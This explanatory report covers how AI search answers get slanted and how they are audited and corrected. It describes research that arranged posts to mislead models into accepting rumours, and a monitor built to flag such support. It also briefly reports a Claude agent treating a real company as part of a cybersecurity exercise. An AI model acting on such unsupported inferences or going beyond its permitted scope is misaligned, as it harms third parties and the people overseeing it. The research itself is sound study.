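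One rumour was that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was the first victim of the *Charlie Hebdo* attack. The posts mentioned him near the start of the attack and later reported his death, but they did not give the order in which people died. In the published example, the model accepted the rumour in all five runs, having inferred from his early mention that he died first. In Sydney, posts about hostages appeared alongside a count of 13 people, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages.

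Accepting some of the other rumours looks less like a mistake. One rumour was that the gunman in a shooting in Ottawa had converted to Islam, and the posts mentioned reports of a conversion, so accepting it took a much smaller inference. Some of the rumours were also unverified rather than false, so some may have been true. Hu and colleagues also call the models overconfident, but the confidence scores are for the models' first reports, which the models wrote before they saw the rumours and which may have made a different claim.

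Further review helped little. When the researchers took a majority vote across the five runs, the models accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A vote can correct mistakes that vary from run to run, but here every run used the same posts and tended to produce the same unsupported conclusion. A separate judge model, which was given the posts and all five reports, accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. The judge was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that had accepted 76.8% of the rumours when tested as one of the 14 models, so a better judge might catch more. Telling two small models to reason step by step about the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours raised their acceptance rates, from 67.8% to 70.9% and from 74.9% to 81.7%.

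None of these rates estimates how often ordinary AI answers go wrong. The procedure arranged the material specifically to mislead and revised it until it was persuasive, whereas usually nobody arranges ordinary search results around one false claim. In a comparison on the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, acceptance was 77.0% with the full procedure and 26.8% with a version that used a single prompt. Leaving out only the step that divided the material into posts and ordered them lowered the rate to 69.7%, so order was probably not the main cause of the difference.

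The models were also fairly old by the time of the study, and newer ones may be more careful. Acceptance fell across three generations of Claude Haiku, from 91.5% to 76.7% to 42.4%. But models can make this mistake without an adversary. Hu and colleagues cite an incident that Anthropic reported in September 2026, in which a Claude agent in a cybersecurity exercise decided that a real company was part of the exercise because the company's name resembled the fictional target's and its systems were accessible from the exercise network. One incident doesn't give a rate either, but the agent made the same kind of unsupported inference.

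### Influence is not evidence

Hu and colleagues then looked for the posts that had led the models to accept the rumour. They used 223 sets of misleading posts and six open models, whose exact answer probabilities they could read. They showed each post to a model by itself and measured how much it raised the odds that the model gave the rumour as its answer. Removing the most influential post from the full set reversed an acceptance in 15.5% of the sets on average, compared with 4.8% for another post chosen at random.

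The influential posts contributed to the false belief, but mainly when they appeared alongside the other posts. When the researchers inserted them into ordinary reports about the same event, average belief in the rumour barely changed.

The researchers could not identify misleading stories by how much the effects of individual posts varied. These effects initially seemed to be a useful signal because they varied more in the misleading sets than in ordinary reporting. To check, the researchers created artificial worlds in which they knew every fact, and generated stories whose conclusions followed from the posts. The effects varied about as much in these sound stories as in the misleading ones, or more. An alarm with a threshold based on short, plain fragments would have flagged 81% to 100% of the sound stories, depending on the model, and 73% to 100% of the misleading ones.

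This makes sense, because good evidence should also change beliefs. One example in the paper is the claim that an airport has closed. Posts about delayed flights and stranded passengers make this plausible, as does an official notice of the closure. Removing any of them might change a model's answer, but only the notice establishes that the airport has closed. Deleting sources one at a time can therefore show which sources an answer depends on, but not whether it should depend on them.

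### A monitor for direct support

For this reason, Hu and colleagues built a program called Grounded Monitor that checks support instead of influence. It takes a claim and a set of posts, and GPT-4.1-mini labels each post in one of four ways. The post establishes the claim by itself, only makes it plausible, counts against it, or is irrelevant. The monitor then scores how strongly the posts promote the claim:

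promotion = (establishing + plausible − contrary) / (half the number of posts, rounded up)

The monitor limits the score to between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if the score is at least 0.5 and no post establishes the claim. Suppose seven posts concern the airport. Four describe delays and crowds, one reports a plane taking off, and two are irrelevant to the claim. The score is (0 + 4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75, so the monitor raises an alarm. If the official notice replaces one of the irrelevant posts, the score rises to 1, but the alarm stays off because the notice establishes the claim.

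The monitor raised an alarm for 91.1% of 158 sets of posts arranged around rumours, and for only 4.4% of comparison sets of ordinary posts about the same events in chronological order. The comparison doesn't show that the monitor can distinguish a good argument from a bad one, because the ordinary posts hardly promoted the rumours, with an average score of 0.09.

A harder test added 80 true claims, along with posts arranged by the same procedure to promote them. When the monitor's alarm went off, the model under test received a warning that no post established the claim and that it should answer "uncertain" if the support was only suggestive. A correct decision meant accepting a true claim or not accepting a rumour. The monitor improved the accuracy of all four models tested, by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points with real names and by 5.6 to 13.7 points in a regenerated version with fictional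 names.

The gains are real, but a model that accepted none of the 238 claims would still score 66.4%, because 158 of them were rumours. With the monitor, the four models scored 68.3% to 76.8% on the fictional version and lower on the original. Models without the monitor also had to answer "true" or "false", so some of the improvement may have come from the new option to answer "uncertain". A control group with that option but no warning would have separated the two effects.

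The monitor's main weakness is that it gives a post full credit only if that post establishes the claim on its own. If one post gives the traffic count for 2024 and another the count for 2025, neither alone establishes that traffic fell. The monitor would class both as merely suggestive and flag simple arithmetic that even Wikipedia allows. It found an establishing post for only 38.8% of the 80 true claims. The rate was 40.3% for claims that stated a single fact and 25.0% (only two of eight) for claims that interpreted several.

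Hu and colleagues suggest extending the monitor so that it lists the premises a conclusion needs, traces each one to a post and checks the steps between them. For example, two altitude readings could establish that a plane descended rapidly if both came from the same aircraft and their times were known. This resembles the search for the missing link, and the extended monitor would accept the traffic figures but still flag the shops.

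Either approach needs someone to state the conclusion first. In the experiments, the researchers gave the monitor the rumour to check. An ordinary answer about the car charge doesn't come with a claim to check, so an auditor who doesn't notice what the two sentences about March and April suggest will have nothing to test.

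## How to audit the whole answer

Most audits of AI search examine one part of the process, such as the credibility of the cited pages or the match between a sentence and its source. To audit the whole answer, an auditor also has to measure which way it leans, choose something to compare it with, and find which step caused the difference.

### What component audits find and miss

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery entered 55,393 trending searches into Google over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google answered 7,583 of them with an AI Overview. The language model Grok 4.1 split the overviews into atomic claims and compared 98,020 of these claims with the text of all the pages cited in the same overview.

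The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. This includes 7.0% that no cited page mentioned, 2.7% that a cited page contradicted, and 1.4% on which the cited pages disagreed with one another.

Xu and colleagues use the easily misread label "omitted" for the largest of these groups, which contains claims that appear in the overview but not in its sources. The study has no category for material that appears in the sources but not in the overview, so the one-sided answer about the car charge would get a perfect score.

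According to the abstract, source quality and claim fidelity are largely independent, so better sources alone would not fix unsupported claims. The study's figures by topic make this look less certain, because the five topics with the best-supported claims (health, politics, science, business and hobbies) are all among the six with the most credible sources. But this pattern across topics might not hold between two answers on the same topic.

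To find out what an answer left out, an auditor needs a list of what it should have included. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. Physicians had written a checklist for each question, with points for content such as the advice that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. GPT-4.1 graded Google's overviews against these checklists.

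The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, and stated errors for only 11%. (The physicians wrote the checklists for chatbot answers, which tend to be longer, so the overviews were at some disadvantage.)

Citation checks would not have predicted these grades. An overview's combined score for accuracy and completeness had a correlation of 0.01 with how well the cited pages supported it. Overviews with no citations scored 40.4%, and those with citations scored 39.2%.

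The checklists also found errors that a more general check missed. GPT-4.1 passed 93.4% of the overviews it checked for factual errors in general. But when the physicians had named a particular inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made such a claim. For a policy dispute, the auditor should write a similar checklist of the main arguments on each side before seeing any answers.

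Other component audits have similar limits. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions to four AI search engines and ran the cited pages through a program that detects machine-written text. The program flagged about 16% of the pages. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the sources are slanted, because both machine-written and human-written pages can be balanced or wholly one-sided.

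Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) suggests how much a fact check alone can miss. It describes a study in which the organization Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. If the answers that failed on accuracy were the ones with factual errors, more than half of the election answers failed only on bias or sources.

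### Undisclosed relationships

Suppose the answer about the car charge says that buses would run faster and cites a report by consultants, without mentioning that the city paid them. The citation is correct, but readers will probably take the report for an independent opinion. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, proposed a way to record such cases in September. The auditor answers four yes-or-no questions:

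1. Does the source have a relationship with the subject of the question?
2. Does the answer adopt the source's claim?
3. Does the relationship affect how a reader should interpret the claim?
4. Does the answer disclose the relationship adequately?

The answer has omitted a relationship if the responses to the four questions are yes, yes, yes and no. If the auditor can't answer one of the questions, the case stays unresolved, even if another response would rule out an omission. Each response can be yes, no or unknown, which gives 81 combinations. One is an omission, 15 are not, and 65 are unresolved. A looser rule that let a single response rule out an omission would resolve 66 of the 81.

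The strict rule prevents an auditor from treating a failure to find a relationship as proof that there isn't one. But ownership and funding are often hard to trace, so the rule might leave most real cases unresolved. Zhou and colleagues tested only whether their software applies the rule correctly to invented records, and give no estimate of how often AI answers omit such relationships. The method also examines one source at a time. To detect a slant, an auditor would have to count the omissions on each side and check, for instance, whether answers name the funders of the opponents' research but not those of the supporters'.

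### Splitting a lean by stage

A more complete audit measures the same thing at several points between the source pool and the answer. For example, an auditor could label each argument about the car charge as for or against, and average the results over many similar questions.

| Where the auditor counts | Arguments for the charge | Change from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Source pool | 50% | |
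| Retrieved documents | 60% | +10 points |
| Cited documents | 64% | +4 points |
| Answer | 75% | +11 points |

The answer leans 25 points toward the supporters relative to the pool. Retrieval added 10 points, the choice of citations 4, and the writing 11. An auditor who compared the answer only with its citations would find just the 11 points from the writing, less than half of the lean.

The auditor has to count the same unit at every stage. Suppose the first three rows counted articles instead of arguments, and each supporting article made three arguments while each opposing article made two. If 64% of the cited articles supported the charge, they would supply 73% of the arguments, since every 100 articles would contain 64 × 3 = 192 supporting arguments and 36 × 2 = 72 opposing ones. Most of the apparent 11-point change at the writing stage would then come from switching units.

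Slants introduced at different stages can also cancel out. If retrieval adds 10 points for the supporters and the writing takes 10 away, the answers look balanced on average until a developer fixes one of the two slants.

The split shows where the lean appeared, but repairing a stage may remove a different amount. In the table, supporters' arguments outnumber opponents' by 1.5 to 1 after retrieval and 3 to 1 in the answer, so the later stages double the ratio. If they would also double an even ratio, balanced retrieval would still produce an answer with a ratio of 2 to 1, or 67%. Repairing retrieval would then remove 8 points, rather than the 10 that appeared there.

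With a live search engine, outsiders can usually see the answer and the pages it cites, but not everything the system retrieved. So they can measure the 14-point gap between the pool and the citations only as a single total, and only if they have a reasonable estimate of the pool.

### Controlled tests

To find out why a stage adds a slant, the auditor has to change one thing and run the system again, and the most useful tests of this kind are simple.

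| Test | What the auditor changes | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Nothing | How much the answer varies by chance |
| Shuffled order | The order of the documents | Whether early or late documents have more influence |
| Mirrored viewpoints | Which side each argument supports, but not its length, position or tone | Whether the system favours a viewpoint or a type of text |
| Removed sources | One document at a time | Which documents the answer depends on |
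| No sources | All the documents | Which way the model leans without any |

Repeated runs come first because they show how large a difference must be before it is unlikely to be chance. If the lean ranges from 0.2 to 0.6 across ten identical runs, a change from 0.4 to 0.5 after shuffling could easily be chance. Repeated runs can also separate stages, as in the Reddit Answers audit.

Mirroring extends the earlier test of swapping the lengths of the two sides' articles by swapping every feature of the text at once. If the answer's lean reverses, the test shows that the form of the articles matters, but not which feature is responsible.

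Mirrored arguments can be false, though. The opposite of "buses would run faster" is "buses would run slower", which a model may give less weight because of what it has learned about traffic. An invented dispute avoids this problem but is less like the questions people ask.

The test without sources would help explain the strange result for health questions. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that citations may be unrelated to accuracy because Gemini answers mostly from its training, because the system finds citations after writing the answer, or because the cited pages are out of date. They could not tell which, and note that finding out would require comparing Gemini's advice with and without retrieval.

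These tests work best on a saved set of documents. If an auditor blocks a website in a live system, the system may fetch another page to replace it, which changes two things at once. Even with saved documents, removing one makes the prompt shorter, so replacing it with a neutral document of the same length is a better comparison.

### Sources that matter only together

Testing sources one at a time can miss a slant that comes from combining them. Suppose source A reports that the car charge began in March, and source B reports that buses were faster in April than in February. An auditor gives the system each possible combination of the two, asks whether the charge is a good idea, and scores the answers from −1 (wholly against) to +1 (wholly for).

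| Sources provided | Average lean |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A only | 0 |
| B only | 0 |
| A and B | +0.6 |

Given both sources, the system writes that the charge has made buses faster, which neither source claims. The interaction effect measures how much of the lean appears only when the sources are together. If v is the average lean for a given set of sources, then

interaction effect = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

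which here is 0.6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.6. The last term corrects for the model's own lean. Suppose the model always leans 0.1 toward the charge, so that the four scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. Subtracting v(A) and v(B) removes the model's lean twice, so the formula adds it back once: 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6.

Removing one source at a time would give confusing results. Removing either A or B lowers the lean by 0.6, so together they seem to account for a lean of 1.2, twice the actual amount.

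Overlapping sources cause the opposite problem. If A and B are copies of the same article, each might produce a lean of 0.5 alone, and the two together might still produce 0.5. Removing either one then changes nothing, even though the lean comes entirely from them. The interaction effect is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.5. A negative interaction can also come from the limits of the scale, because two sources that each produce a lean of 0.8 cannot produce 1.6 together.

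A large interaction effect can be legitimate. The traffic counts for 2024 and 2025 would have one, because both are needed to show that traffic fell. The auditor therefore still has to check whether the sources support the conclusion.

Measuring an interaction effect takes many runs because the effect combines four uncertain averages. If the scores for a given set of sources have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of twenty runs has a standard error of 0.067, and the interaction effect has a standard error of twice that, or 0.13. Twenty runs per set would therefore be enough to distinguish an effect of 0.6 from noise, but not an effect of 0.2.

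Testing every pair among ten sources takes 56 combinations: one with no sources, ten with one source, and 45 with two. At twenty runs each, that is 1,120 answers. If none of the 45 pairs really interacted, about two would still look statistically significant by chance, so the auditor should rerun any striking pair.

Even this would miss an effect that needs three sources, like the one in the drug reviews. Ten sources have 1,024 subsets, so it makes sense to start by testing the groups that a person suspects of slanting the answer together.

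### Tests that look only at answers

AI companies mostly test for political bias by asking matched questions and comparing the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair come from opposite sides, such as a request for an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy and another for one defending the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported.

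| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The ranking calls for some caution because Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation) but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Claude's system prompt tells it to be even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can make a noticeable difference.

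Having a Claude model grade other Claude models is less of a problem than it might seem. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdict on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar evaluation agreed only 85% of the time. The graders differed partly over what even-handedness means. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one response was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Claude marked such pairs down, and the gap between the two graders was largest for Llama 4.

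A model can also pass the test but give slanted answers to neutral questions. For example, it might write equally good essays for and against the car charge, but mention only the benefits when someone asks what the charge would do.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), from October of that year, does include neutral questions. It covers 100 topics with five questions each, which range from an emotionally charged liberal wording through a neutral one to a charged conservative wording. A version of GPT-5 scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

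- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another without being asked to
- refusing to discuss a political question without good reason

Uneven coverage is the closest of these to the slant in the car-charge answer. OpenAI reports that it was among the three most common kinds of bias, along with personal opinions and amplification. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had the largest effect. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than the older models'.

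OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. That estimate covers all responses, including recipes and computer code, so the rate among answers to political questions could be much higher.

Both evaluations provide little evidence about AI search. OpenAI left out web search because it involves separate systems for retrieval and source selection. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 92% and 95%, respectively, of more than 600 questions about the US midterm elections, but it doesn't report whether the resulting answers were slanted.

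Adding web search to these evaluations would fill part of the gap, but the results still wouldn't show where the slant came from. The system in the earlier table gradually reaches 75% in favour. Another might retrieve documents that are already 75% in favour and summarize them faithfully, while a third might retrieve a balanced set and introduce all of the slant when it writes the answer. All three would get the same score, but a developer would have to fix different parts of each.

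### Reader-based tests

Scores for the text can't show whether a slant changes what people believe. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested this in an experiment with 2,004 US adults, reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. (This is a different Xu from the one who studied AI Overviews.) The experiment was preregistered, meaning that they published their hypotheses and methods in advance.

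Each participant saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four of the twelve results on each page described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw an AI summary of about 100 words that covered only the benefits or only the harms. GPT-4o wrote the summaries using only the results on the page. They are a clear case of emergent slant relative to the whole page, although the researchers requested the slant.

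The table shows each summary's effect in standard deviations, compared with no summary. Every effect is in the direction of the summary.

| Outcome | Benefits only | Harms only |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | 0.09* | 0.21 |
| Policy support | 0.04* | 0.23 |

*Not statistically significant.

By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small and one of 0.5 is medium. On the six-point attitude scale, the two kinds of summary shifted attitudes by 0.38 and 0.40 points in opposite directions, so readers of the same twelve results ended up 0.77 points apart. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top increased the harm summaries' effect on attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations but had no significant effect on intentions or policy support.

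These effects could be smaller in ordinary use, because the summaries were completely one-sided and participants answered the questions immediately afterwards. They could also be larger, because all participants had the balanced results in front of them, whereas real users may not look past the summary, as the 1% click rate in the Pew study suggests. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased the share of searches that ended without a click by 33%.

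To audit a real answer in this way, researchers could give one group the answer, another group all its sources, and compare their conclusions. The main obstacle is the cost of recruiting enough people. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 390 people per group under the usual statistical conventions, and an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,570. Few companies will run such a test for every update, so reader tests are probably most useful for checking whether a cheaper measure matches what people conclude from an answer.

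A slanted answer may also change what readers think other people believe. Someone who reads four arguments for the car charge might conclude that most experts support it, whether or not the arguments convince them. Xu and colleagues asked participants about their own views, but not about what they thought others believed. An auditor could ask readers to guess how many of the ten articles support the charge, then compare their guesses with the actual number.

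It is easier to ask readers whether an answer seems biased. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in chatbots' answers on contentious topics. Agreement between opponents is better evidence of slant than complaints from one side. But readers can notice an omission only if they already know what is missing, so the people who know least about the car charge are the least likely to notice that an answer left out the objections to it.

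### Errors of the auditor

Two audits of the same product can reach very different results. Xu and colleagues found that cited pages supported 94.8% of the claims in AI Overviews about health, while Agnoli and colleagues found support for 56.7% of cited statements. Xu and colleagues used short trending searches, only 74 of which produced an overview about health, and checked each claim against every page the overview cited. Agnoli and colleagues used longer, harder questions and a different program to check the answers.

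That program was too strict, and the way Agnoli and colleagues corrected for it is useful more generally. Human coders checked a sample of 100 statements and judged 67 of them supported. The program accepted 51 of those 67, or 76.1%, and 3 of the other 33, or 9.1%. If the true share of supported statements is p, the program should therefore accept

0.761p + 0.091(1 − p)

of all statements. It accepted 47.1%, which gives p = 56.7%. The correction is only as good as the human sample, and with 100 statements the margin of error runs from 45.3% to 68.6%.

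A classifier that labels arguments by political side needs its accuracy checked separately for each side. Suppose it correctly labels 90% of the arguments for the car charge but only 70% of those against, and labels the rest neutral. If an answer has 50 arguments on each side, the classifier will count 45 for and 35 against, so the balanced answer will appear to be 56% in favour.

Pages that the auditor can't read cause errors too. Xu and colleagues did not collect social media posts or videos, so a claim that came from one of them could look unsupported. They calculate that if those sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Agnoli and colleagues instead put 10.9% of statements in a separate category because a cited page was unreadable and the other pages did not support the statement. This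 approach is better because it doesn't count missing evidence as a failure.

The source pool is often the largest unknown. Auditors tend to use ordinary search results instead, but in the study by Xu and colleagues, 29.8% of the websites that overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. The comparison also depends on how far down the page the auditor looks. The cited websites were more credible on average than those on the whole first page (0.73 compared with 0.62), but slightly less credible than the top three results.

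Political audits have the same difficulty. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models before major elections* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) compared mentions of parties and issues with past votes, polls and media coverage. Before the 2024 European elections, search engines mentioned the far right more than any of these would predict. That is stronger evidence than a comparison with equal shares, although a mention may be critical. The US results depended heavily on labelling the economy a Republican issue. In Google's results, 83% of the issues mattered more to Republican voters, but the share fell to 62% when the researchers excluded the economy, which matters to nearly everyone.

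A test's instructions can create much of the lean it measures. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a 2026 *Washington Post* test in which 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the newspaper limited answers to 30 words. It reports the results of removing this and other conditions one after another.

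| Conditions | GPT-5.5, only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8, only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No writing instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions also removed | 15.8% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources, which most Republicans would also oppose.

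The rerun doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is neutral, because 72.6% of its answers leaned at least slightly left under stricter scoring that also counted any preference between the arguments. A 30-word limit is unrealistic for a chatbot, but search summaries are often short, so it matters that shorter answers were more one-sided.

AI systems also change during an audit. Xu and colleagues found that Google showed an overview for 13.7% of searches across their whole study, but for 32.1% on the day of the Artemis II moon launch. Web pages change too. Weather overviews seemed wrong about half the time, largely because the forecasts had been updated before the researchers' crawler reached them. An auditor should save the answer, the cited pages and the search results at the same time.

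The easiest error to avoid is using too small a sample. If a system has no lean, 50 answers will still split 60–40 or more unevenly about one time in five, while 200 answers will do so less than one time in a hundred. The extra answers have to come from different questions, because asking about the car charge 200 times would measure that one answer precisely but show almost nothing about how the system handles other disputes.

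## Methods for reducing the slant

A developer whose system leans toward the car charge can change which documents it reads, how it writes, or how its answers present disagreement. Researchers have tested all three approaches, though mostly on models that are now old.

### Choosing documents to offset the model

*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, from May 2026, describes a method called FARO. It predicts how far each document will tilt the answers, then picks a set whose tilts should cancel the model's own. The prediction uses a linear equation. For a system that reads k documents,

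R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_kE_k + L

R is the bias of the answers to a set of questions. In the political test, it is the share of answers on the conservative side minus the share on the liberal side, so it runs from −1 to +1. E₁ is the same score for the documents in first position, E₂ for those in second position, and so on. The weight w₁ measures how strongly the first document influences the model's answers, and L is the lean that remains when the documents are balanced at every position.

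Suppose a system reads two documents with weights of 0.4 and 0.2, and L is −0.3, a liberal lean. With balanced documents, the answers score −0.3. They score zero if 0.4E₁ + 0.2E₂ = 0.3. Setting both E₁ and E₂ to 0.5 achieves this, which means putting a conservative document in each position 75% of the time.

The researchers estimated the weights for four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used 200 neutral political questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer, and varied the mix of documents at each position. A second test used questions that could be answered with a man or a woman, such as which philosopher's work had an impact. To test the equation, they fitted it to four fifths of the mixes and predicted the rest. It explained 90% to 99% of the variation in political bias. The lowest figure was 40%, for gender bias with five documents and Gemma 2, perhaps because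 that model often refused to answer.

FARO then scores each candidate document by its relevance minus an adjustment for its lean. It tries 81 sizes of adjustment and keeps the most relevant selection whose predicted bias is between −0.1 and 0.1. The table shows the measured political bias with five documents. Relevance is 1 for the five most relevant of 20 candidates and 0 for the five least relevant.

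| Model | No documents | Ordinary retrieval | FARO | Relevance with FARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.72 | −0.25 | 0.04 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.13 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.23 | −0.37 | 0.08 | 0.893 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.80 | −0.42 | −0.04 | 0.877 |

The measured bias met the target in 17 of 24 cases, across both kinds of bias and sets of two, three and five documents. Gemma's political bias barely moved. Its relevance score of 1.000 suggests that FARO left the documents unchanged because the equation wrongly predicted that they already met the target.

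Choosing the documents took less than half a second for the whole question set. Fitting the equation takes much more computation. With five documents, the researchers tried 243 mixes on each of 200 questions, which required 48,600 answers from each model.

The main objection is that FARO selects documents for their lean. The political collection was already perfectly balanced, so the method had to make the retrieved set lopsided to offset the models' own lean. A user who followed the links would find a surplus of conservative sources and might reasonably conclude that the system was biased, though this matters less if most users read only the answer. A second problem is that the target applies to all 200 questions together, so one-sided answers in opposite directions can cancel out. The models had only two options for each question, however, so they could not give a balanced answer anyway.

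Other retrieval methods consider the viewpoints in the documents without trying to offset the model's slant. *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG* (2026) ranks documents by how much each is predicted to add to the viewpoints already covered. This is better than looking for varied text, since two differently worded articles may take the same position. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) labels the opinions in each document before indexing it. On seller forums and hotel reviews, this brought the mix of sentiment 18% to 48% closer to that of the whole collection, and human evaluators preferred the resulting answers 79.2% of the time.

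An option that takes fewer resources is to have a language model reword the question before the search. Goyal and colleagues tested this on six retrievers. Rewording roughly halved the average strength of the retrievers' preferences, but the number of statistically significant preferences fell only from 21 to 13.

### Training on fairer summaries

Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, train the summarizer itself. Their method, FairPO, makes its own training examples:

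1. The model summarizes a set of documents, and the program finds which type of document the summary overrepresents most and which it underrepresents most.
2. The program removes a few documents of the first type, 10% of the set, and the model writes a second summary. It writes a third after the program instead removes documents of the other type.
3. The program marks the summary with the best Equal Coverage score as preferred and the one with the worst as rejected.
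4. Training makes the model more likely to write the preferred summary and less likely to write the rejected one. Summaries that would counteract a consistent lean across the training set count for more.

The researchers trained three models on product reviews and two collections of tweets. The scores below are in percentage points, averaged over the three datasets, and a lower score is fairer.

| Model | Equal Coverage before | After | Coverage Parity before | After |
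|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.14 | 4.53 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.12 | 4.04 | 1.57 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.11 | 4.15 | 1.35 | 0.46 |

FairPO reduced Coverage Parity by 62% to 73% but Equal Coverage by only 12% to 21%, so it reduces a consistent lean more than unevenness in a single summary. Ordinary preference training, with pairs chosen by the same score, achieved about two thirds of FairPO's reduction in Equal Coverage.

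FairPO is trained on the same measure used to evaluate it, so the human test is important. Annotators compared 30 pairs of summaries and judged FairPO's summary fairer in 18 pairs and the one from ordinary preference training fairer in nine. In ratings by a separate model, FairPO preserved fluency, relevance and factual accuracy, whereas a prompt asking for fairness made Gemma's summaries much worse on all three. To use FairPO, a developer needs labelled training documents and access to the model's weights. Li and colleagues also trained for one domain at a time, so a model trained on product reviews may not be fairer about politics.

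A simpler approach is to generate several summaries and keep the best one. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) found that this worked better than prompting when summarizing political perspectives, and that preference training on the selected summaries then improved faithfulness.

### Asking the model to count first

People often reason better about "8 out of 10" than about a probability of 80%. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) tested in *REFER* whether the same is true of language models. They prompted the model to count the positive and negative reviews, then write a balanced summary that reflects those numbers. This method adds only two sentences to an ordinary prompt and needs no training.

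Tests of the counting prompt used 900 sets of eight product reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were balanced, and the rest were split about 75–25 one way or the other. When GPT-4o mini also had to reason step by step, counting reduced the mismatch between opinions in the reviews and in the summary from 30.2 to 25.9, and the share of unfair summaries fell from 55.2% to 51.4%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the same prompt raised the mismatch from 25.5 to 30.0. In an example from the paper, this small model skipped the counting and went straight to the summary.

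On the tweets, the prompt improved some scores but not others. With step-by-step reasoning, it reduced Llama 3.1 70B's mismatch from 38.4 to 33.0, but the share of unfair summaries stayed at about 67%. That share was close to two thirds for every model and prompt. Two thirds of the tweet sets were also lopsided, so perhaps the unfair summaries were the ones of lopsided sets, whatever the prompt. Similarly, no prompt did much to improve the tone toward named people in the FairNews tests by Huang and colleagues.

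Giving the model the true counts worked best. This suggests that a separate program should do the counting, although a real system would have only that program's counts and would pass on any errors in them.

### Mapping events and opinions before writing

*Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs* (Lei and Huang, 2025) describes a method in which a program maps the events in several news articles before a model summarizes them. The map records which events came before, caused, or formed part of others. It also links reports of the same event in different articles and labels the moral judgment attached to each event. The summarizer receives the map as a table along with the articles. Open models also receive a numerical version of it, which the researchers trained them to use.

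In one example, the articles cover a court's refusal to reinstate President Trump's travel ban. The right-leaning article adds that the vice president vowed to protect Americans, and the left-leaning article adds that Trump was challenging constitutional checks on his power. Without the map, Llama 2's summary repeated the constitutional criticism and left out the refusal. With the map, its summary reported the refusal and left out the criticism.

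The test used 307 groups of three articles, one each from the left, centre and right, with neutral summaries by experts at AllSides as the reference. GPT-4's polarization score fell from 75.9 to 31.8 when it first reasoned through such a map. Much of this gain may come from the model learning what a neutral summary looks like. A single example summary, with no map, reduced GPT-3.5's score from 77.3 to 44.3, 73% of the reduction that the map achieved. For a version of Llama 2 already trained on neutral summaries, the map reduced the score only from 30.3 to 27.9, but human evaluators found fewer invented details in its summaries with the map.

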